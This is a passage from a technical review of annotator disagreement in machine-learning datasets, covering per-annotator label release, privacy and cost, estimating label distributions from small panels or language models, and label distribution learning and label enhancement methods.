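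Community Alignment also addresses a problem that extra labelling can't fix, because annotators can disagree only about the responses they see. If all four responses reflect the same values, an annotator with different values has no response that fits theirs. An experiment in the paper compared responses drawn independently with responses that one model wrote together after being told to represent diverse values. A second model then picked the response closest to a given value, such as a traditional outlook. When judged on that value, models fine-tuned on the varied responses beat the original model about 70–90% of the time, while models fine-tuned on the independent responses performed close to chance. Because a model made the picks, the experiment tests the effect of which responses are offered, not how people would label them.

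| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Fields about each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | 350 | Gender, race, age group |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | 60–70 | about 400 | Country, gender, race, age group, education |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 comments | 262 | 8.7 on average | about 50 | Gender, race, age, education |
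| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 6.7 on average | about 50 | Gender, race, age, education |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | at least 24 | 40 | Region, gender, age, moral values |
| PRISM | 68,371 responses | 1,500 | 1 | about 46 | Detailed demographics, stated values, AI use |
| DIVE | 1,000 images | 637 | about 32 | about 50 | Gender, age group, ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | Country, age, gender, ethnicity |
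| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | 100 | 150 | 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures |

Most of these projects deliberately picked disputed or provocative items, so their disagreement rates don't carry over to ordinary content.

### The argument for release

Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that a majority label doesn't represent all annotators equally well. Across eight yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, they measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labeled disgust, and similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 who labeled sentiment. These kappa values overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority label.

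Low agreement can also come from carelessness, so the researchers checked whether it varied by group in the sentiment data. Agreement averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant gap, while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.26. Race therefore explains little about who is poorly represented, which is a reason to publish individual labels as well as group averages.

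They recommend that dataset builders release every annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to combine them. They also recommend releasing demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly" and documenting how the project recruited annotators and assigned items to them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics, so a project can describe its annotators as a group without linking demographics to individual labels.

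### Privacy and cost

Removing names doesn't make annotators anonymous. The 104 people in DICES-350 fall into 30 combinations of gender, race and age group, an average of three or four people per combination. Someone who knows that a colleague took part could narrow the colleague's data down to a few records, each with 350 judgments on subjects such as race and politics. PRISM carries a greater risk because it records more about each person and includes the conversations, some of which concern abortion, religion, workplace disputes or intimate relationships.

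Kirk and colleagues replaced identities with codes, checked the text for personal details, obtained consent for public release and offered to remove a person's data on request. Their terms forbid users from identifying anyone. They acknowledge that a risk remains. The ban works only if users obey it, and removing a record doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

A safer approach is to collect or publish fewer fields. Davani and colleagues chose not to ask about sexual orientation, and set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because recording that information is unsafe in many countries. The DICES survey asked about disability and sexual orientation, but neither is among the fields that Aroyo and colleagues list for the released rows. Leaving out demographic fields rules out group comparisons but barely weakens an annotator-specific model. A person's demographics are the same on every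 item, so with enough labels per person the identifier captures their effect. The fields help mainly with predicting the labels of people who aren't in the dataset, and they may not help much even then. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

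Annotators may also decline to share information about themselves. In POPQUORN's offensiveness task, more than 95% of annotators filled in the demographic questionnaire, which let them decline to answer any question. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test across cultures, 107 contributors in Singapore and Korea received a voluntary survey after the work, and 34 replied. The survey was anonymous, which protects the contributors but prevents matching their answers to their labels.

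Collecting many labels per item is expensive. Annotators in DICES-350 took a median of two minutes per conversation, so collecting 123 labels for each of the 350 conversations took roughly 1,400 hours. Three labels each would take 35 hours, so 1,400 hours would cover about 40 times as many conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,340 conversations may be too few to show how disagreement depends on content. Rastogi and colleagues paid each annotator $22.50 to label about 50 images, which came to about $14 per image across all its annotators.

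This objection applies only to collecting more labels. A project that already has three to five labels per item can publish them at almost no extra cost. Researchers can use them to make soft labels and, if each person labelled enough items, to train annotator-specific models. The labels are much less useful for comparing groups on a single item, because the most even way to divide five annotators between two groups is three and two. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that three to five labels per item are too few to trace disagreement to groups, and that about 20 are usually enough.

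Publishing every label also means publishing careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues published the labels of annotators they had flagged, and Rastogi and colleagues published those of people who failed attention checks, but both excluded these labels from their main results. Users can therefore apply a different filter. They might do so, for example, if they worry that Homan and colleagues lost minority opinions by treating frequent disagreement with others as a sign of unreliability.

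## Estimating a label distribution from a few annotators

Most projects have three to five labels per item, so their soft labels are rough estimates of the human label distribution. The size of the error can be calculated with elementary probability. Recruiting more annotators per item reduces the error, and researchers have looked for cheaper ways to do the same.

### How far off a small panel is

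Suppose a share pₖ of the population would choose label k, and a project picks m annotators at random. The number who choose label k has a binomial distribution with variance m·pₖ(1 − pₖ). Dividing that number by m gives the observed share, which has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/m. Because the observed share is right on average, its variance is also its expected squared error. Adding up the labels, whose true shares sum to one, gives

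expected squared error = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/m = (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)/m

For the 60/40 comment, 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, so five annotators give an error of 0.48/5 = 0.096.

| Annotators | 60/40 split | 90/10 split | Even three-way split | Typical error in the 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.667 | 49 points |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 28 points |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.133 | 22 points |
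| 10 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 15 points |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 5 points |

The last column is the standard deviation, and halving it takes four times as many annotators. The formula also gives the noise floor, which is the error that even a perfect model shows when the reference comes from a few annotators. It assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the target population. If they all come from one country, adding more of them improves the estimate of that country's opinion but not of the world's.

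Small panels also make people appear to agree more than they do. Five annotators all agree on about 9% of items that split people 60/40, and 1 − Σₖ pₖ² computed from five votes is 20% too low on average.

For a contested item, the majority label is a far worse estimate of the label distribution than the shares of annotators who chose each label. With five annotators and a 60/40 item, the expected squared error is 0.447 for the majority label and 0.096 for the shares. On a 95/5 item the majority label is better, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.019 for the shares, because a single dissenter in five turns a 5% minority into 20%. Raw shares from small panels are therefore a poor choice for datasets in which nearly all annotators agree on nearly every item.

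### Adding votes that nobody cast

If all five annotators choose "severe", the observed share is 100%, which is almost certainly too high. A common repair adds a few imaginary votes to every label. With nₖ real votes for label k, K possible labels and a added votes per label, the estimate becomes

(nₖ + a) / (m + K·a)

If all five annotators choose the same label in a two-label task, adding one vote per label lowers that label's estimated share from 100% to 6/7, or 86%. Statisticians call this smoothing with a prior, because 6/7 is the best estimate if you thought every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely before seeing the votes.

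The added votes pull every estimate towards an even split. This helps when people are divided and hurts when they aren't:

| True split | Error of five raw votes | Error with one added vote per label |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| 90/10 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| 99/1 | 0.004 | 0.041 |

With five annotators and two labels, smoothing by adding one vote per label makes the estimate worse once more than about 87% of people agree. The damage is greater when there are many labels. In a ten-label task, adding one vote per label turns five unanimous votes for "bird" into an estimate of 6/15, or 40%, while adding a tenth of a vote per label gives a more sensible 85%. Researchers can also have many people label each item in a small sample, see how divided the labels usually are, and choose the number of added votes to match.

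Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested smoothing by training a language model on labels from random subsets of the annotators in ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 labels per pair. With ten annotators per pair and a third of a vote added to each of the three labels, the model's KL divergence from the human shares on new pairs was 0.137, compared with 0.136 when it was trained on all 100 annotators' labels. But smoothing didn't significantly improve how well the model predicted which pairs divide people. That makes sense, because when every pair has ten votes, the added votes move all the label shares toward an even split by the same factor, so a pair that looked more divided than another still does.

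### Asking each annotator for more than a vote

An annotator who is torn between two labels has to pick one, so the label doesn't record the doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, instead asked 248 people for probabilities on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten labels. Most of the photographs had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators. Each person named the likeliest label and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second label, and ticked any labels that the image definitely didn't show. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the labels that the person hadn't ruled out. They then averaged about six people's answers per image.

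To see whether these answers could replace a large panel, they trained image classifiers on 7,000 photographs and varied the labels of only 900. The loss below is the cross-entropy against the CIFAR-10H label shares on 3,000 other photographs, so lower is better.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | People per photograph | Total annotator time per photograph | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard label | – | – | 2.026 |
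| Equal probability for all ten labels | 0 | 0 | 1.599 |
| Shares of CIFAR-10H votes | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.325 |
| Averaged probabilities | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.369 |

Labels made from six people's probabilities worked about as well as labels made from 51 people's votes, and the difference was within the margin of error. But labels with equal probabilities, which require no annotators, gave about 60% of the improvement over hard labels. Most of the 900 photographs were ambiguous, and any label that kept the classifier from being certain about them helped.

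The method reduces the number of annotators but not the total time they spend. The median annotator took 32 seconds per photograph to give probabilities and 1.8 seconds to vote. At the study's base pay of $8 an hour, six people's probabilities cost about 43 cents per photograph and 51 votes cost 20 cents. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear once they count total time. In the 32 seconds that one person needs to state probabilities, a project could collect about 18 votes. On an item that splits 60/40, an estimate from 18 votes has a typical error of 12 percentage points, and one person's stated probability would have to be at least that accurate to be worth the time. The method makes more sense in fields such as medicine, where a project may not be able to find 18 annotators.

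A shorter questionnaire may keep most of the benefit. When the researchers simulated annotators who named their two most likely labels without probabilities, the loss was 1.300, compared with 1.281 for the full questionnaire under the same training method. They estimate that the shorter questionnaire would take six people 77 seconds in total, assuming every question takes equally long.

Averaged probabilities also measure something different from votes. If every annotator is 51% sure of "truck" and 49% sure of "automobile", they all vote "truck", so the human label distribution is 100/0 while the average probability is 51/49. Collins and colleagues count this as an advantage, because votes don't record doubt. But a project that wants to know how the public would vote needs to ask annotators to predict those votes. The questionnaire partly did this, since its instructions were to consider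 how 100 other crowd workers might respond.

Annotators can also rate their confidence, which is quicker than giving probabilities. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. One to three people labelled each tweet as for, against, hesitant or irrelevant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings were converted to probabilities from 0.6 to 1. When their confidence was low, annotators could also give a second choice. The first choice gets the probability from the confidence rating, and the remaining probability goes to the second choice or, if there is none, is split equally among the other labels. The soft label is the average across annotators.

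One person's 70% may be another's 90%, so Wu and colleagues adjust each rating in two steps. First they combine the confidence with a starting probability of one in four, since there are four labels, which turns 0.7 into 0.44. Then they check how often the annotator's labels match other people's. Suppose an annotator says "against" for 80% of the tweets that others called "against", and for 10% of the rest. The probability rises to

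(0.8 × 0.44) / (0.8 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.56) = 0.86

The first step is questionable, because an annotator who says 70% has presumably already allowed for there being four options. The second step suits the paper's assumption that each tweet has one true label, but not the estimation of a human label distribution, because it gives less weight to people who consistently hold a minority view. Wu and colleagues also warn that it would reward poor annotators who agree with one another.

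### Borrowing votes from similar items

If ten comments are alike and each has five labels, a project could treat them as one comment with 50 labels. Weerasooriya and colleagues (2023), whose work Kohli cites, cluster similar items this way to predict label distributions. If all ten comments really have a 60/40 split, pooling lowers the expected squared error from 0.096 to 0.0096.

Comments that look alike can still divide people differently. If a comment's true split is 60/40 but its cluster averages 75/25, the pooled estimate misses by 15 points on each label. This adds 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 to the squared error, no matter how many votes the project collects. With at most 0.0075 from sampling, the total is about 0.05, roughly half the error from using only the comment's own five votes and about the same as from using ten. If the cluster averages 85/15, pooling adds 0.125, which makes it worse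 than using the five votes alone. Pooling is therefore useful for very small panels, but it is most likely to fail on a comment that divides people when its neighbours don't.

### Four explanations and a language model

Annotators can also explain their labels, and a language model can use the explanations to estimate how a larger group would vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tried this on 341 inference pairs that had explanations from four linguists in VariErr and votes from 100 crowd workers in ChaosNLI. They gave a model each pair as a multiple-choice question with the options A, B and C, and included the linguists' explanations as comments. To get the estimate, they took the model's scores for A, B and C as the first character of its answer and converted them to probabilities. They averaged over all six orders of the labels because models tend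 to favour whichever option comes first.

The table compares each estimate with the 100 votes. Total variation distance is the share of votes that would have to change for two distributions to match.

| Estimate | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all three labels | 0.350 | 0.364 |
| Five original MNLI labels | 0.295 | 1.242 |
| Four linguists' labels | 0.296 | 3.604 |
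| Mixtral, no explanations | 0.342 | 0.434 |
| Mixtral, explanations with labels | 0.232 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.260 | 0.231 |
| Llama 3, explanations with labels | 0.245 | 0.212 |

With explanations, both models came closer to the 100 votes than the linguists' labels did. Explanations made a large difference for Mixtral but a small one for Llama 3, which beat the linguists' labels even without them. The KL column is misleading for small panels. An estimate from four votes often gives 0% to a label that received some of the 100 votes, which makes the KL divergence infinite, so a finite figure depends on how the software replaces the zeros. By this measure, an uninformed guess appears to be ten times better than the labels of four linguists.

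A close match on each item doesn't guarantee useful training labels either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on several sets of labels and measured its F1 score (how well it picks the top label). The score was 0.517 with Mixtral's best estimates, 0.559 with the linguists' labels, 0.568 with Llama 3's best estimates, and 0.646 with the real 100-vote shares. They suggest that distances computed item by item don't capture whether an estimate correctly separates the items from one another, and propose a measure called distance correlation to capture this. It ranks Llama 3 above Mixtral, at about 0.80 to 0.71, but gives the linguists' labels only 0.69, even though they trained a better classifier than Mixtral's estimates.

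Written explanations are expensive, so later work has language models write them. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) gives a model the human labels and asks it to write a reason for each. These explanations worked about as well as the linguists' for estimating the distribution. The method gets more from a few annotators but still needs their labels, and replacing annotators altogether is harder.

### Language models as the whole panel

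Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 language models, each picking one label, as a substitute for human annotators. They measured the squared error of the panel's label shares against ChaosNLI's 100 human votes. They then used the sampling-error formula, averaged over 1,000 items per task, to find how many randomly drawn people would have the same error. The panel's error equalled that of 2.3 people on the MNLI pairs, 3.8 on the SNLI pairs and 3.4 on a third task, choosing the likelier of two hypotheses. For a similar panel judging whether online comments are toxic, the figure was 1.5.

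Adding more models would barely help. By the paper's extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would estimate the label distribution about as well as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human annotators on the three ChaosNLI tasks. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one model to the next, but these models make many of the same errors.

The models' votes match the human votes worst on the items where people disagree most, which is where the label distribution matters most. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with 100 human votes on each ChaosNLI item. The total variation distance was 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Some of that increase would occur with nine people too, because a small sample gives a noisier estimate when opinion is divided. But nine randomly drawn people would average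 a distance of only about 0.19 on an item that splits 40/35/25, so the models do much worse than sampling error would explain.

Models may still be able to find the contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human annotators. A project could use this to decide where to send extra annotators, even if it doesn't trust the models' estimates of the label shares. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025) gives evidence against relying on a single model. It reports that models struggle to predict disagreement when they have no repeated human labels to learn from. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which generally improves models, made them worse at predicting it.

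In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same natural language inference instructions as human annotators and treated each response as if it came from a separate participant. They varied the models' generation settings, used different sizes of the same model, and pooled different models. Ensembles could produce label distributions similar to people's, but their judgments and patterns of disagreement differed from people's. The models' explanations were longer and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models are useful for generating diverse annotations but can't simply replace human annotators.

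Li, Yu and Li's panel may understate what models can do, because each model gave only one label, which hides its uncertainty just as a single human vote does. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, for a probability for every label. On 3,575 news sentences, each labelled factual, opinion or mixed by five people, these probabilities were about half as far from the human shares as the same models' top labels were. On hate speech comments the improvement was smaller, about 9% to 23%. Part of the remaining distance is sampling error in the human shares, because each sentence had only five votes and some comments had only two.

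Wang and Li recommend using the probabilities only with a correction based on human labels. They have people label a random sample of texts, estimate the models' average error from it, and correct for that error across the whole collection. With this correction, using probabilities instead of top labels gave more precise results for all three models on all three datasets. Reaching the same precision took about 6–12% fewer human labels on the news sentences, but only 0–6% fewer on hate speech. The correction works for averages and trends across a collection, but it can't fix the estimated distribution of any one text.

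### More items or more labels per item

A project with a budget for B labels can collect m labels for each of B/m items. The best m depends on how the labels will be used.

If the aim is an average, such as the share of readers who find a typical comment severe, one label per comment is best. Let s² be the variance of the true shares between comments, and v the average of p(1 − p) within them. The estimated average then has variance

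(s² + v/m) / (B/m) = (m·s² + v) / B

which grows with m. For example, with 1,000 labels, s² = 0.06 and v = 0.15, the typical error is 1.4 points with one label on each of 1,000 comments and 2.7 points with ten labels on each of 100. Repeated labels on the same comment say nothing new about the other comments. Dorner and Hardt, cited by Li, Yu and Li, reach a similar conclusion for comparing classifiers on yes-or-no tasks, where under certain assumptions a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones.

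One label per item can also be enough for training. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each item, the expected cross-entropy loss is the same as with the full human label distribution as the target. A model trained on enough items can therefore learn the distribution from these single labels, which it can't do from majority labels. Experiments are needed to determine how many items are enough.

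Kohli kept the same 2,179 training pairs from ChaosNLI and varied the number of annotators. The table shows the correlation between the model's uncertainty about a new pair and how much people disagree about it. The percentages are shares of the improvement from majority labels to 100 annotators.

| Annotators per pair | KL divergence from human shares | Improvement | Correlation with disagreement | Improvement |
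|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Three annotators are enough for most of the gain in KL divergence, even though the estimated shares for each pair are far off, because the errors on different pairs partly cancel in training. Ranking the pairs by how much they divide people takes more annotators. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while the ranking also depends on the small shares. The same gap appeared on DICES-990, the chatbot safety dataset, where three annotators were enough for 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in correlation.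 Both results are somewhat optimistic for a small project, because Kohli used the full panel's shares on separate validation items to decide when to stop training.

Going from three annotators to ten on these pairs takes about 15,000 more labels and lowers KL divergence by 0.010. The same number of labels would cover about 5,000 new pairs with three annotators each. Kohli didn't test that alternative and calls the best split between more pairs and more annotators per pair an open question. Zhang and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared 10,000 items with one label each to 1,000 items with ten, but that comparison is too coarse to locate the best point in between.

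Test items need more labels than training items because the project has to know the label distribution of each test item and can't rely on errors cancelling out. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend about 20 annotators per item for tracing disagreement to groups. That is a sensible starting point for test items, though their estimates stayed somewhat unstable however many people took part.

Some projects save money by collecting three labels and asking more people only when those three disagree. This misses many contested items, since three annotators will agree by chance on 28% of items where the population splits 60/40. Sending a random sample of the unanimous items to more annotators would show how many the project is missing.

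## Label distribution learning and label enhancement

The estimates so far all start from people's answers about an item. *Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) sets out a more general framework, in which a model learns to predict proportions whether or not they came from votes. Each item gets a number between 0 and 1 for every label, and the numbers sum to 1. Geng calls each number a description degree, meaning the label's share of a full description of the item.

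*Multi-View Semi-Supervised Label Distribution Learning with Local Structure Complementarity* (2025) gives the example of a landscape photograph. If the list has nine labels, three kinds of learning would treat it as follows:

| Kind of learning | Question about the photo | Answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label | Which label describes it? | mountain | 9 |
| Multi-label | Which labels describe it? | mountain, sky, cloud | 511 |
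| Label distribution | How much does each label describe it? | mountain 0.665, sky 0.213, cloud 0.122 | infinitely many |

A description degree differs from the share of annotators who choose a label. Geng writes that it is not the probability that a label is correct, because every label with a degree above zero is correct. If 100 people named the main subject of a photo with three correct labels, all of them might say "mountain", and the human label distribution would be 100/0/0. When annotators split 60/40 between "moderate" and "severe" on a comment, each may think that one label describes it completely. Both kinds of numbers are nonnegative and sum to one, so the same algorithms work on either, but a model that predicts one doesn't necessarily predict the other.

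The sum-to-one rule also assumes a complete list of labels that don't overlap. *Fuzzy Label* (2025) argues that real labels do overlap. For example, adding "landscape" to the list would lower the degree of "mountain" for the same photo.

### Three families of algorithm

Geng's "problem transformation" methods turn label distribution learning into ordinary classification. A photo described as 0.665 "mountain", 0.213 "sky" and 0.122 "cloud" becomes three copies, each with one of those labels and its weight. The methods then sample a new training set according to the weights, train a standard classifier on it, and use the classifier's predicted probabilities as description degrees.

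"Algorithm adaptation" changes an existing method so that it accepts distributions. The simplest version finds the training photos most similar to a new one and averages their distributions. *Enhance and Reuse* (2026) takes the same approach with deep forest, a layered ensemble of decision trees.

"Specialised algorithms" directly minimise the distance between predicted and reference distributions. Geng's model gives each label a weight θ for every feature x of the item and turns the resulting scores into proportions:

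p(y|x) = exp(Σₖ θ_{y,k} xₖ) / Σ_{y′} exp(Σₖ θ_{y′,k} xₖ)

Training then works as follows, shown for the mountain photo with a single feature equal to 1:

1. Set all weights to zero. The prediction is 33/33/33 for mountain, sky and cloud.
2. Subtract the reference from the prediction. "Mountain" is 33 points too low, "sky" 12 too high and "cloud" 21 too high.
3. Multiply each gap by the feature's value, and move the weight the opposite way. With a step size of 1, the next prediction is 45/29/26.
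4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

With many items, each step uses the gaps summed over all of them, because the items share the same weights. Geng's faster version, SA-BFGS, uses the results of earlier steps to choose the direction and length of the next one. It minimises the KL divergence, so when the references are shares of votes, this is soft-label training of a linear classifier. Later sections cover the same training in neural networks.

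Geng compared six algorithms on 15 real datasets. One measure was Chebyshev distance, the largest gap between the predicted and true distributions on any single label. SA-BFGS had the smallest average Chebyshev distance on all 15 datasets. Averaging the distributions of similar items ranked third overall and beat the resampling methods. According to Geng, this is because averaging keeps each distribution whole, while resampling can miss labels with small degrees.

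### Where the benchmark distributions come from

Geng's experiments show that the specialised algorithms predict proportions well. Whether they predict people's opinions well depends on where the reference proportions came from, and in most of the datasets they came from something else:

| Dataset | Source of the proportions | Shares of people? |
|---|---|---|
| One artificial set | A formula | No |
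| Ten yeast sets | A gene's activity at successive times in an experiment | No |
| Human Gene | A gene's activity across 68 diseases | No |
| Natural Scene | Ten people's rankings of the relevant labels, merged by an optimiser | No |
| SJAFFE and SBU_3DFE | Average scores for six emotions in a face, from 60 and 23 people | No |
| Movie | Netflix users' star ratings | Yes |

The two face datasets do involve people, but their proportions depend on the scoring scale as well as on disagreement. Suppose the five-level scale runs from 1 to 5, and everyone gives a face 5 for happiness and 1 for each of the other five emotions. Dividing the scores by their total gives happiness 50% and each other emotion 10%, which looks like disagreement even though everyone gave the same scores.

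The Movie dataset is a proper test of label distribution learning because it has about 7,000 ratings per film, so the sampling error in the share of ratings at each level is below one percentage point. SA-BFGS predicted these shares from facts such as genre, director and budget, and its largest error among a film's shares averaged 14 percentage points across films. The shares describe only the people who chose to watch and rate each film.

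Some recent work still relies mostly on yeast data. *Concentration Distribution Learning from Label Distributions* (2025) uses 12 datasets, eight from yeast and four from the face and scene sets, and none contains shares of votes.

Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, objected that almost all earlier work in the field had treated its label distributions as accurate, when many were small samples of votes from a larger population. *Label Distribution Learning with Biased Annotations by Learning Multi-Label Representation* (2025) makes a similar complaint about annotators' biases.

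Weerasooriya and colleagues proposed pooling the votes of items with similar vote shares, but their test of this method is hard to interpret. On one task about job-related tweets, a typical item was pooled with 967 of the 1,000 training items, so nearly every item ended up with the same distribution. They then scored the predictions against the pooled distributions instead of the original votes. The KL divergence fell from 1.088 to 0.021 and accuracy rose from 54% to 100%, as one would expect if the model only had to learn to give nearly the same answer for every item.

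### Recovering a distribution from plain labels

Most datasets list only the labels that apply to each item, with no distribution over them. *Label Enhancement for Label Distribution Learning* (Xu, Tao and Geng, 2018) introduced the term "label enhancement" for recovering a distribution from such a list. Some earlier methods used a fixed formula. For estimating age from a face, for example, Geng had given the person's actual age the highest weight and nearby ages lower weights. *D3O* (2026) also deals with ordered labels, but aims to recover distributions that reflect how ambiguous each item is.

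Xu and colleagues' method, GLLE, relies on the assumption that similar items should have similar distributions. Let lᵢ be item i's plain labels, written as ones and zeros, and dᵢ the values to recover. GLLE minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − lᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖²

The first term keeps the recovered values close to the plain labels, the second makes the recovered values of similar items closer to each other, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The similarity aᵢⱼ is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2) if one item is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A softmax, the same exponential formula as in Geng's model, then turns the recovered values into proportions.

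For example, two photos have similarity 0.5, and λ = 1. Photo A has the labels "mountain" and "sky", and photo B has only "mountain", so their values for "sky" are 1 and 0. Keeping those values gives a loss of 0.5 × 1² = 0.5. Moving both to 0.5 also gives a loss of 0.5, because each is then half a unit from its original label. The loss is smallest, at 0.25, when A has 0.75 and B has 0.25.

| Photo | Plain labels (mountain, sky, cloud) | Values after minimising | Recovered distribution |
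|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 47%, 36%, 17% |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 54%, 26%, 20% |

In the plain labels, "mountain" and "sky" are equally important in A, and "sky" and "cloud" are equally irrelevant in B. Using information from the neighbour gives the two labels in each pair different values. Each value can vary freely in the example, whereas GLLE computes all of them with one function of the items' features.

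"Cloud" gets 17% and 20% although neither photo was marked with that label. *Label Distribution Learning from Logical Label* (2023) criticises GLLE-type methods for this and would keep unmarked labels at zero. Zero is right if the annotator ruled the label out, but a positive value may be right if the annotator stopped after the most obvious label.

The softmax also flattens the result, regardless of the neighbours. A marked label with value 1 gets only about 2.7 times the share of an unmarked label with value 0, so if one of 18 labels is marked, it would get 14% and each of the others 5%. This suits data in which all the labels have similar shares, but it would badly understate agreement among people who nearly all chose the same label.

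To test GLLE, Xu and colleagues took datasets with known distributions and reduced each distribution to plain labels by keeping the largest until their total passed one half. The mountain photo would keep only "mountain". They then recovered distributions from these labels and compared them with the originals. GLLE had the lowest Chebyshev distance of five methods on 13 of 15 datasets, including all ten from yeast. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the degrees in some yeast sets are "almost equal". The comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline of giving every label the same share.

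The results are weaker on the four datasets that came from people. The table compares GLLE with label propagation, an older method that repeatedly mixes each item's labels with those of similar items. The last column gives the error of SA-BFGS in Geng's experiments, where it was trained on the original distributions and tested on new items.

| Dataset | GLLE | Label propagation | SA-BFGS on unseen items |
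|---|---|---|---|
| SJAFFE (faces) | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| SBU_3DFE (faces) | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| Natural Scene | 0.296 | 0.275 | 0.322 |
| Movie | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.136 |

On SBU_3DFE and Movie, GLLE's label distributions were less accurate than those predicted by a model trained on real distributions, even though GLLE had each item's plain labels and the model had never seen the items. If a project can afford to collect distributions for some of its items, training on those may therefore be better than recovering distributions for all of them from plain labels.

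The similarity assumption can also fail. *Label Information Bottleneck for Label Enhancement* (2023) points out that two pictures of faces can be similar because they show the same person, even if the emotions differ. This could affect SJAFFE, whose 213 pictures show only ten women. The paper proposes a neural network, LIB, that tries to filter out such irrelevant information before recovering the label distribution.

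### One extra fact per label

A project can collect a little more information about each item instead of inferring its label distribution from other items. In *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2025) supplement each single label with the most likely alternative. They assign 90% to the chosen label and 10% to the alternative. In a second version, they name the two most likely alternatives and assign 5% to each.

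They also prove which errors in a soft label come from where. Let c be the true probability of the chosen label and ĉ the probability that the soft label gives it. Let r and r̂ be the true and assumed proportions among the remaining labels. Then the KL divergence between the true distribution and the soft label is

(1 − c) · D(r‖r̂) + c log(c/ĉ) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − ĉ))

Only the first term depends on the extra fact, and the other two depend only on the chosen label's probability. Sugiyama and Uchida conclude that the extra information should describe the labels the annotator didn't choose, and needn't include confidence in the chosen one.

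Someone still has to set the confidence ĉ, and the choice matters. Suppose people split 60/30/10 between "moderate", "severe" and "mild", and the soft label is 90/5/5. The divergence is 0.364, of which 0.052 comes from treating "severe" and "mild" as equally likely and 0.311 from giving "moderate" 90% instead of 60%. On a contested item, a fixed 90% can do more harm than a poor guess about the alternatives.

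In the experiments, the extra fact improved accuracy. The table shows results for models trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One hard label | 66.5% |
| Label smoothing, 90% on the chosen label | 66.7% |
| One alternative | 70.3% |
| Two alternatives | 70.9% |
| GLLE | 37.2% |
| Full distributions | 79.9% |

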